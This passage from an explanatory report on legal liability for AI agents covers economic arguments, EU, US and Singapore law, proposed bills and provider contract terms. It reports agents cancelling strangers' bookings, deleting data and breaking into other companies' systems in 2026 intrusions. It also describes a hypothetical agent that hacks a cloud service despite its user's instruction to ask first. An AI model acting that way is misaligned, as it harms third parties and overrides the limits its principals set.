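Reducing activity isn't always desirable. Suppose the extra agent also saves hotels €30 a year by releasing unwanted rooms early, and the travel company can't charge them for it. The agent's total benefit is then €55, which exceeds the €40 of harm, but a strictly liable company would still not run it. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the cost in such cases, for example through subsidies. That seems fairer than leaving the cost with whichever group loses its rooms.

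### The case for the developer

The developer controls the design and usually knows most about how the agent fails. If it has 10,000 agents in service, a €300,000 improvement costs €30 per agent and protects everyone. Without that improvement, each customer would have to work around the same flaw separately. There are also far fewer developers than deployers, so victims and courts have fewer firms to deal with. Herbosch adds that developers can spread the cost of precautions through their prices, and that the opacity of AI makes it hard for anyone else to detect or repair defects.

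Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She would also hold companies that host or deploy models partly responsible when their choices contribute to the harm. Lior is less worried than some other scholars about the opacity of AI systems. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the data behind the decision. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking may be a similar case.

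Li and colleagues consider all the firms that help to create or run an AI system. They favour strict liability for developers and what they call backend operators, such as cloud and data services that keep the system working after its release. They would normally hold frontend operators, who decide when and how to use the system, liable only for fault. A system provider that hosts an agent and updates it every week would seem to be a backend operator.

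Weil would treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. His main reason is that AI safety remains an unsolved technical problem, so a company can follow best practice and still release something dangerous. This argument is strongest for agents that can break into other organisations' systems. A hotel-booking agent is harder to see as abnormally dangerous, although the same underlying model might power both.

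Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Victims would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, much as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, also defends negligence, with qualifications, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability a "siren song".

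Critics of wider developer liability worry most about innovation. *How should AI liability work* says software has been the main driver of American innovation and growth for at least two decades, and warns that tort liability could bring its dynamism to a "dramatic halt". According to Weil (2025) in *The Case for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, fears that differing state rules would also put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Without the legal department that a large company can afford, a start-up with ten employees may not survive one serious lawsuit, even if it wins.

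Weil replies that if AI's benefits are much larger than its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at nearly the same pace. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm approached the benefits, and he thinks they should slow down then. This is persuasive to the extent that developers can collect the benefits through their prices, but it doesn't address benefits that go to other people, and it doesn't help the start-up. A clear exception to developer liability for careless deployment would help somewhat, because a developer would no longer have to pay for mistakes that its customers could have prevented.

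### The case for the deployer

The deployer chooses the task, the permissions and the amount of supervision. A developer may not know that a travel company has given its agent the password to an account that can cancel any room in a hotel. Herbosch emphasises that most deployers rely on AI voluntarily. A doctor can decide whether to use an AI system to read scans, while the patient may not know the doctor is using one.

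If the deployer itself suffers the loss, Herbosch sees a case for making it bear at least part of that loss, since a deployer that can always recover its losses has less reason to be careful. He would make developers of highly complex systems strictly liable to their customers, but reduce what they owe when a customer was careless.

Outside victims didn't choose the agent and usually can't protect themselves from it. Herbosch would give them a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The deployer's duty of care would increase with what it knew about the agent and its limits. For a simple system that the deployer fully understood, the duty could come close to strict liability. This would give the developer a reason to explain its product properly, because a well-informed deployer would carry more of the responsibility.

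*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) divides responsibility according to where the problem comes from. If a car park uses AI to read number plates and the government changes the plate format, the developer should update the system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park should bear the loss. The paper recommends joint liability when people deliberately manipulate a system that the developer and deployer keep updating. Many cases involving agents would fall into this group, such as when a dishonest website feeds an agent misleading instructions. For open-source models, the paper would place responsibility first on the deployer that adapted the model for its own purpose.

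The best objection to charging deployers is that supervision may achieve little. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that AI systems often produce too much for people to check, and that a sample can easily miss rare failures. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a supervisor who checks 500 actions has only about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty component that caused the error is not.

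But a deployer can take away an agent's access to other people's bookings without understanding its reasoning. Li and colleagues accept that deployers have less influence as systems become more autonomous, but would still hold deployers responsible for what they control, such as maintenance and updates. A court could reasonably blame the travel company for giving its agent unlimited permissions, but it would be much less reasonable to blame a clerk for missing one bad cancellation among 400.

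### When a person checks the AI's work

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models how liability affects this kind of supervision. An operator, equivalent to a deployer, uses an AI system's advice to decide whether to do something profitable that might harm outsiders. Sometimes the system works from false information, and its advice is then no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the advice, but a check doesn't always catch bad advice. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the operator can't see how much the developer has spent.

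If the operator is liable, it checks whenever checking is worth the cost, but the developer invests nothing in quality because it owes no damages and can't charge extra for quality its customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the operator has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the operator liable can be better only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost.

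In one illustration, a risky action is worth 4 to the operator. It has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case outsiders lose 20 and the operator suffers reputational damage worth 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of the bad answers. A liable operator ignores a system that is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks favourable advice from one that is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and trusts a more reliable one without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the operator never checks.

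The best payer therefore changes as the technology improves. In the illustration, the operator should be liable if the system would be less than about 65% reliable without any investment by the developer. (A system at that level gives the right answer about 83% of the time, since half of its coin tosses are right.) Above that level, the developer should be liable, because its investment is worth more than the operator's checks. A legislature that adopted a rule for agents should probably review it every few years.

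Better supervision can also make the AI less reliable. If an operator catches 80% of the bad answers, a liable developer saves only a fifth as much in damages from each improvement in reliability as it would without supervision, so it invests less. Concern about reputation can lead an operator that owes no damages to avoid a useful system altogether, because it knows that it wouldn't bother to check the advice.

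De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator has checked. This rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift the blame. Once the system is good enough that operators stop checking, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing. The rule in the travel example avoids this problem as long as courts don't call a deployer careless for skipping a check that costs more than the harm it would prevent. The developer should then remain liable.

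### The case for the user

The user instructs the agent and gets the benefit. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user who exploits an agent's known dangers to cause harm can be negligent. If the user deliberately bypasses strong safeguards, the resulting harm may fall outside the developer's responsibility, although this defence has limits. Herbosch similarly argues that it would make little sense to put all the blame on the developer when someone replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings.

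However, many users can't judge what an agent will do. Someone who asks for a place in a gym class leaves the method to the agent, and may never have imagined that it could cancel another person's reservation. A long list of warnings doesn't solve this, because few people will read it and the developer may not know about the danger either. Herbosch would therefore hold users accountable only to the extent that they can make an informed decision.

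*Acting with AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to how the user and the agent worked together. When the agent does the planning, much as an independent contractor would, more of the responsibility shifts to the developer. This approach works best when courts can reconstruct who decided what, which depends on good logs.

In the gym case, both the order of events and the user's experience would matter. He ran OpenClaw himself and sells AI products to businesses, so a court could reasonably expect more of him than of someone who had bought a ready-made assistant. His attempt to restore the stranger's place counts in his favour, but it doesn't change who benefited.

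People may also want to blame the agent itself, which can't pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), three mock jurors considered a leaked manuscript and assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If the deployer took over the AI's share, it would bear 55%. If jurors instead divided the AI's share among all three parties in proportion to their fault, the victim's share would rise to about 12%. On a loss of €100,000, the victim would then receive roughly €2,000 less because nobody had decided who pays the AI's share. The law should specify this before a jury divides the fault.

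### Harm that nobody could foresee

In the travel example, the €40 of harm that remains when both firms take care is still foreseeable. Nobody knows which booking the agent will cancel, but the developer can estimate how often it will happen and include the cost in its price. A completely unknown type of failure is harder to deal with, because nobody could have prevented it or set money aside for it.

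Li and colleagues would limit developers' strict liability to risks that were predictable from the scientific knowledge of the time. They argue that making developers pay for other harm would do little to prevent it and could discourage useful products. They would compensate victims of such harm through a separate scheme. By contrast, Parisi describes a rule of manufacturer residual liability in *Liability or no liability?*, under which the manufacturer bears all remaining losses, even when no defect caused the accident.

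Parisi's position has two practical advantages. It avoids arguments about what the industry knew in a particular month, which could be long and expensive when the technology changes quickly. It also gives developers a reason to look for unknown dangers. If ignorance were a complete defence, a developer might prefer not to run a test that could reveal a problem.

Even under a rule like Li and colleagues', courts should rarely accept that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. Herbosch observes that the type of output from existing AI systems is generally foreseeable, even when the particular output isn't. *Operational Agency* would treat developers as knowing about any risk identified in their own logs or internal assessments. After the intrusions of 2026, a developer could hardly claim to be surprised if an agent left a test and entered another company's systems.

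Some harm will still be unforeseen, and making the victim bear the cost is the hardest choice to justify, because the victim had even less chance of foreseeing it than the developer. If the developer can prove that it tested the agent properly and found no sign of the danger, a fund financed by producer fees could pay, up to a limit; otherwise, the developer should pay.

### Paying the victim first

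Dividing the blame can take years, and victims shouldn't have to wait for it. Suppose a court would eventually hold the developer responsible for 70% of the €10,000 loss and the travel company for 30%. If the victims can prove only the travel company's share, they get €3,000. The law could instead make one party pay the whole €10,000 and give it recourse, the right to recover some or all of the money from the others. The travel company would pay the victims and then claim €7,000 from the developer.

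This arrangement leaves the argument over fault to the two firms, which have a contract, technical staff and most of the logs. The victims may know only that their rooms have disappeared. The arrangement can also preserve the incentives in the worked example, because the final division still depends on who was careless. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a version in which an insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from the liable parties.

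Recourse has to be cheap, or the first payer will bear the whole loss. If the travel company would have to spend €8,000 on lawyers to recover €7,000, it will drop the claim. If that happens regularly, the developer has no reason to take care, and the total cost in the example rises from €80 to €85. The law could reduce this danger by giving the first payer access to the other side's logs and letting firms settle a year's claims together. Developers also shouldn't be able to remove the right of recourse in their standard terms. Kretschmer and colleagues propose a similar restriction, which would stop developers from using contracts to shift their duty to correct unlawful results onto deployers or users.

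The system provider should usually pay first. It would already be registered for the producer fee, and it often has the logs and the customer's payment details. If there is no system provider, the deployer should pay, or the user who runs the agent independently. Victims could still claim from another responsible party if that were easier, but they couldn't collect twice for the same loss.

System providers would object to paying for harm caused by customers who deliberately misuse their agents. Providers should be able to recover the full amount from these customers, but some will have disappeared or have no money. The alternative is to make the victim find the customer, although the provider is far more likely to know who the customer is. An exception for deliberate misuse might be fair if the provider had to prove that the customer defeated reasonable safeguards, and had to identify the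 customer to the victim.

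## What current law says about who pays

EU law will soon require the company behind a defective AI agent to compensate victims without proof of fault, but only for some kinds of harm and only if the victim is an individual rather than an organisation. The United States and Singapore have no equivalent statute for agents, so victims there rely mainly on negligence, contract and anti-hacking law. All three legal systems handle personal injury better than lost money and staff time, which make up most of the costs third parties have borne from agents so far.

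### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't mention software, and it lists software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, add that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the manufacturer's servers, so hosted agents are products too.

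A directive takes effect through national laws, and some governments are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported on 4 December in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian business blog, that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill. Directives generally bind governments rather than private companies, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old law for a while.

Agents already on sale also stay under the old rules at first. But under the recitals, an agent counts as a new product from the day its provider substantially modifies it through an update. Providers replace the models behind their agents so often that many agents will probably come under the new rules fairly soon.

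The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, sells it under their own name or builds it for their own use. For an agent, that is normally the system provider. A shop that puts its own brand on another firm's agent is also a manufacturer, as is a hotel chain that builds an agent for itself. The developer of the underlying model would usually be the manufacturer of a component. If the model was the defective part, the victim could claim the full amount from either the model developer or the agent's manufacturer.

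Under the directive, neither an ordinary user nor a deployer that uses someone else's agent unchanged owes anything. National law may still make them pay for harm caused by their own carelessness.

Under the directive, a deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially changing the agent. A change is generally substantial if it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. If a travel company retrained a customer service agent to cancel bookings without asking, the company would probably be liable for wrongful cancellations, but not for a defect in a part of the agent it had left alone.

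Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. OpenClaw, the free software in the gym case, would probably qualify, as long as nobody charged for it or collected users' personal data in return. A company that built OpenClaw into a commercial agent would be liable for defects in OpenClaw as well as in the rest of the agent.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from an importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a victim harmed by a physical product can claim from the firm that stores and ships it, but an agent running on a server abroad has no such firm. An app store would be liable only if it gave customers the impression that it or a trader under its control supplied the agent, and then failed for a month to identify a responsible company in the EU. Some victims may therefore have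 nobody in the EU to sue.

### Proving a defect

An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, how it works with other products and whether it can keep learning. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe just by adding a warning. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product that could develop unexpected behaviour, as most agents can.

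The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. That would be very hard with an AI system, so the directive makes it easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't. The court must also presume a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example by failing to keep logs that the law requires.

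In technically complex cases, the victim may only have to show that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The manufacturer can try to rebut any resulting presumption.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This resembles the limit Li and colleagues favour for unforeseeable risks. But the relevant knowledge includes whatever experts learn while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a manufacturer that can send updates still has control. The provider of a hosted agent therefore can't rely only on what experts knew when the agent launched. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

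Under the directive, someone else's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In the earlier hotel booking example, the rule with the lowest total cost made the travel company pay when it had been careless. The directive would still make the manufacturer of a defective agent pay the victim in full, and national law would decide whether the manufacturer could recover anything from the travel company.

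Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. This helps people who find out months later that an agent was involved. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on the market.

### The losses it leaves out

The directive compensates only damage suffered by human beings. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, meaning money lost without any of these kinds of damage. It also does not cover a breach of privacy by itself, although data protection law may provide compensation for that.

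The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, but its exclusion for data also covers data used only partly for work. If a defective agent ruins a laptop and a file that someone uses for both work and private life, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for the file.

Here is how the directive would treat some losses like those in the inventory, assuming that the agent was defective:

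| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A library pays for extra server capacity | No | An organisation bears a purely financial loss |
| A volunteer spends an evening checking a false security report | No | Lost time alone doesn't count |
| A company rebuilds its systems after an intrusion | No | Companies can't claim |
| A guest pays €150 more for another hotel after a wrongful cancellation | No | The loss is purely financial |
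| An agent deletes a stranger's private photos | Yes | The stranger has lost personal data |
| A patient's condition worsens after an agent cancels an appointment | Yes | The patient has suffered an injury |

The first four losses are much closer to what agents have done than the last two are. Users who lose money face the same problem as strangers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and notes that the directive won't change this.

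The intrusions by developers' internal agents would probably fall outside the directive for a further reason. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. A company testing an unreleased agent on its own computers in the United States could probably prove this.

The directive lets governments set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims who get nothing because nobody is liable or the liable firm is insolvent. A producer fee on agents would be a suitable source of funding. But this provision covers people harmed by defective products, so a government that wanted to pay websites for server load would need a separate law.

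### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Victims not covered by the Product Liability Directive have to rely on national law, which varies. For example, French courts can generally award compensation for purely financial loss when someone was at fault, while German courts do so only in limited circumstances.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, the directive would have let courts presume a causal link in certain cases unless the defendant rebutted it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. A business could have benefited, but would still have needed to show fault, and national law would still have decided which losses counted.

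A 2024 study for the European Parliament recommended that the proposed AI Liability Directive also cover general-purpose AI. The Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and the official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October, according to the EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

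The intrusions of 2026 have revived the argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October parliamentary debate in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development, which would close one of the gaps in the Product Liability Directive. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility among the firms behind an AI system. The Commission does not appear to have made a new proposal.

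### What the AI Act settles

The AI Act does not decide who compensates a victim, though Kokalari has a point about safety rules. The Act imposes duties on providers, which develop AI systems or models, and on deployers, which use AI systems professionally. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes is not a deployer. A company that breaks the rules may have to pay a fine, but the victim doesn't receive it. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions.

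The Act could help victims indirectly, because a company's failure to meet a safety requirement can lead a court to presume that its product was defective. But the Act's most demanding duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. An agent that books gym classes would probably not be high-risk. The EU has also postponed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

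### Negligence, products and hacking in the United States

American liability law comes mainly from the states. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused a loss by failing to meet it. The developer, system provider, deployer and user could all be defendants, and many states divide the damages according to fault.

The economic loss rule is the main obstacle to recovering most downstream costs. Courts generally don't allow strangers to recover purely financial losses through negligence claims, partly because one mistake can cost a very large number of people money. A shop that loses sales when agents overload its website would have difficulty recovering them from the provider, however careless the provider had been.

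Product liability has the same limitation, because it normally requires injury or property damage. The victim must also show a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and courts disagree about when software is a product. Still, Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that existing product liability and consumer protection law can provide much of what is needed.

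Hacking law is better suited to clean-up costs. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue for the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring its systems if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the intruder must have acted intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that this kind of requirement, written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

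Most of the best-known lawsuits against AI companies concern what chatbots told their users, but a few concern agents or who in the chain pays. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and California hacking laws, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent had entered customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission while posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that the customers' permission was enough. Website owners will have a much stronger claim against system providers if they can forbid agents that their customers have authorised.

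Axios reports that patients who say AI wrongly denied them medical care have sued the health insurers that deployed it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant instead sued Workday, which supplied hiring software to employers. In 2024, a federal court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning on their behalf. IMDA cites the case when it asks whether system providers must now comply with laws that used to apply only to their customers.

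### American statutes and bills

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The law keeps responsibility with people and companies but doesn't determine which of them should pay.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical commentary in Reason, explains that developers would be liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The bill appears to treat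 a deployer like a developer only in limited cases, mainly when the deployer substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the system. A deployer that only gave an agent too many permissions might therefore escape liability under the bill. Neither chamber appears to have passed it.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill around the start of October 2026 that would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Roll Call reports that when Hawley announced the bill, he said AI firms would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

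This division is sensible, but recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means someone knew about a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that connected a test to the internet by mistake might have been negligent without being reckless. The bill would help victims of such mistakes only if it left their other claims in place.

Other senators have been negotiating a duty of care that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). That duty would not cover smaller harms such as a cancelled hotel booking. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the override included California's rule on autonomy or ordinary negligence claims, most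 victims of agents could have less protection than they have now.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' AI, provided that the developers disclose how it works and where it fails. The professionals would remain responsible for their own decisions. A House Democrat has instead proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress does not appear to have enacted either proposal.

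AI executives also signed safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called them "morally binding", but a moral obligation alone does little to help someone seeking compensation.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, has drafted a model bill for states. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, July 2026) would classify frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It covers models that can work in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause serious harm, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure, if they escaped meaningful human control. It would apply to an ordinary booking agent if the agent ran on such a model.

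A court would decide whether a model was defective by considering factors such as testing, security and whether a person could realistically have stopped the harm. An emergency stop that nobody could use in time wouldn't necessarily help the developer. The developer would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and the court could draw conclusions against it if they were missing. As in California, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

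The developer, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole amount from any one of them. The firm that paid could then recover a share from the others, based mainly on how much each contributed to the harm and what it knew about the risks. A contract could not require the others to reimburse the developer.

The bill defines a deployer to include anyone who uses a frontier model, even for private purposes, so a victim could in principle demand full damages from someone who paid $20 a month for an agent. However, the bill makes each party jointly liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. A defendant might argue that these words limit its liability to its own share of the damages, which would defeat the purpose of joint liability. A state that adopts the bill should clarify this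 wording and probably treat private users separately.

The bill also treats modified models more strictly than the EU directive does. A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But this defense fails if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. Since a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards, the developer of an open-weight model would often remain liable for versions it had never seen. This would encourage caution before a release, but might also discourage some developers from publishing their models at all.

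The model bill leaves the definition of a defect to each state's existing law and does not explicitly cover purely financial losses. Unless a state added that coverage, most businesses that bear downstream costs would gain little. No state appears to have adopted the bill.

### Singapore's agent that broke into a cloud service

Singapore has no special liability law for AI. Its product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses caused by AI, according to IMDA, so victims rely mostly on negligence claims. Some members of IMDA's working group suggested borrowing from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case that made landowners strictly liable for dangerous things that escape from their land. Other members didn't think an AI agent was dangerous in that sense.

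The working group tested the law on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y and tells it to ask her before taking any high-impact step. One night, it has to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. It needs a document with her details, but Z, the cloud company that stores it, is down for maintenance. The agent recognises that hacking into Z would be a high-impact step, but does it without asking because Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. Z suffers more downtime, and the agent accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

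Each actor's position would depend on the type of liability:

| Actor | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable if its safety training, testing or disclosure of known risks was inadequate | Could share liability from the start |
| Supplier of the browser tool | Probably not liable, since the tool worked as intended, unless it should have blocked the attack | Not among the paper's examples |
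| System provider Y | Liable if its testing, safeguards or approval features were inadequate | Could share liability and pay first |
| Alice | Liable only if she did less than a reasonable non-technical user would | Not among the paper's examples |
| Cloud company Z | A claimant, though poor security could reduce its damages | Could claim from any liable firm |
| Z's other customers | Claimants | Could claim from any liable firm |

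A negligence claim could fail before the court considered anyone's safeguards, because Singapore's courts require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties and Y had no dealings with Z's other customers. If Y owed them a duty of care, it might owe one to almost everybody. The working group's best counterargument was that companies intend to sell agents at scale, and customers expect those companies to keep fixing security problems.

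The claimants would also have to show that the type of loss was foreseeable, though usually not the exact way it happened. For example, a company that runs a trading agent might not expect it to steal from other people's accounts, but it should expect that the agent could lose people money. Hacking is a more drastic step for an assistant that books classes, and the working group thought a court might consider the resulting losses too remote. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, and the intrusions that developers have disclosed since May strengthen their argument.

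If everyone took reasonable care and the agent hacked Z anyway, Z and its customers would bear their own losses under negligence law.

Under the form of strict liability that the group considered, the developer, system provider and any deployer could share liability, and the law could name one of them to pay first. Critics worried that careful firms would be treated no better than careless ones. This objection is fairly weak, since a careful firm should cause fewer accidents and therefore pay less. Their worry that companies would face unlimited claims is more serious. The paper mentions capping the amount or limiting how far liability extends, perhaps to one "hop" from the agent. A one-hop limit might compensate Z but not the customers whose data leaked. The group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, did not recommend either system.

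Mistaken orders raise the different question of whether the transaction is binding. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades because the programmer who wrote the winning side's software had not known about the mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. It isn't clear that courts would apply the majority's test to AI agents, which may make choices that no programmer considered. If they did, a shop could probably enforce an agent's absurd order more often, and the user would bear more of the loss.

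### The gym case under three legal systems

If the gym case happened after the new EU rules took effect, the stranger would probably receive little or nothing in the EU, California or Singapore.

The EU directive doesn't cover the loss of a place on a waiting list, because that is neither an injury nor damage to property. It doesn't cover the data the agent deleted either, because the gym used that data for its business. Under national law, the stranger could sue the man who ran the agent, but would have to show that he was at fault and that the place had some value. In California, the man could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but the stranger would still have to prove negligence and a loss that the courts recognise. In Singapore, the stranger would have to show a sufficiently close relationship with the man and a measurable loss. A court might expect more care from the man than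 from a non-technical user like Alice.

The results differ more if the loss is larger:

| Loss | EU | California | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger loses a place on the waiting list | Nothing under the directive, and probably little under national law | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| The stranger also loses a €200 course fee | Depends on national law; easier in France than in Germany | Difficult, because the loss is purely financial | Possible, if the relationship is close enough |
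| The gym spends €8,000 investigating | Only national law, including contract | Possible under hacking law, if the gym can prove intent, or under contract | Possible under contract, and perhaps negligence |
| The agent cancels a stranger's medical appointment, and the stranger's condition worsens | The manufacturer pays if the agent was defective | Any party that was negligent pays; product liability may also apply | Any party that was negligent pays |

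The gym has a better chance than the stranger because the man was presumably its customer. If its terms prohibited automated cancellations, it could sue him for breaking them without proving he was careless or intended to hack anything.

The patient would have the strongest claim in the EU, at least if the agent was an ordinary commercial product. The system provider there would have to disclose its logs, and it would owe the full amount even if the user was also careless. In California or Singapore, the patient would have to work out which party was negligent, although a California court might instead accept that the agent was a product with an unsafe design.

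But if the agent was OpenClaw, the EU patient could lose most of that advantage. The open-source project would probably be exempt, so the patient would have to claim that Anthropic's model was itself defective. Anthropic could answer that the fault lay in how OpenClaw gave the model access to the booking system. If the court agreed, the patient could only sue the man for negligence, and he might not be able to pay.

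## Contracts, insurance and payers that cannot pay

A company that a court orders to pay for an AI agent's mistake may not end up bearing the cost. A contract may let it recover the money from a customer, or an insurer may pay on its behalf. It may also have so little money that the victim still bears most of the loss.

### What two providers' contracts provide

The rules for agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them in a way that suits the task. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for all "Actions", while warning that these may not work as the user intended.

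The table compares these consumer terms and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) with two business contracts, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. An indemnity is a promise to cover what somebody else has to pay.

| | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic, individuals | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | The service broadly matches its documentation | None | None about how well the service works |
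| Most the provider owes the customer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees |
| Provider's indemnity | None | Intellectual property claims | None | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | None | Claims about the customer's applications, content or misuse | Claims about any use of the service | Claims about the customer's inputs or misuse |

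Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to business customers for test versions to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's business agreement excludes all liability for test versions.

Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. A business can recover more, but its potential losses are also larger. Suppose a travel company pays OpenAI $50,000 a year for the model behind its booking agent, and the agent causes a hotel $2 million in losses. If the hotel wins that amount from the travel company, the travel company can normally recover no more than $50,000 from OpenAI.

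If the hotel sues OpenAI instead and wins, OpenAI can ask the travel company to reimburse it, because the claim concerns the travel company's application. The agreement does not cap indemnities. Under the agreement, the travel company bears at least $1.95 million whichever firm the hotel sues. American courts often interpret indemnities narrowly when the protected company was itself careless, so OpenAI might not recover everything.

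Providers can offer more when customers insist. Several began covering copyright claims in 2023, when businesses feared being sued over AI-generated text and images. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a similar promise in these terms about harm an agent causes to third parties.

### Why customers accept the risk and strangers don't have to

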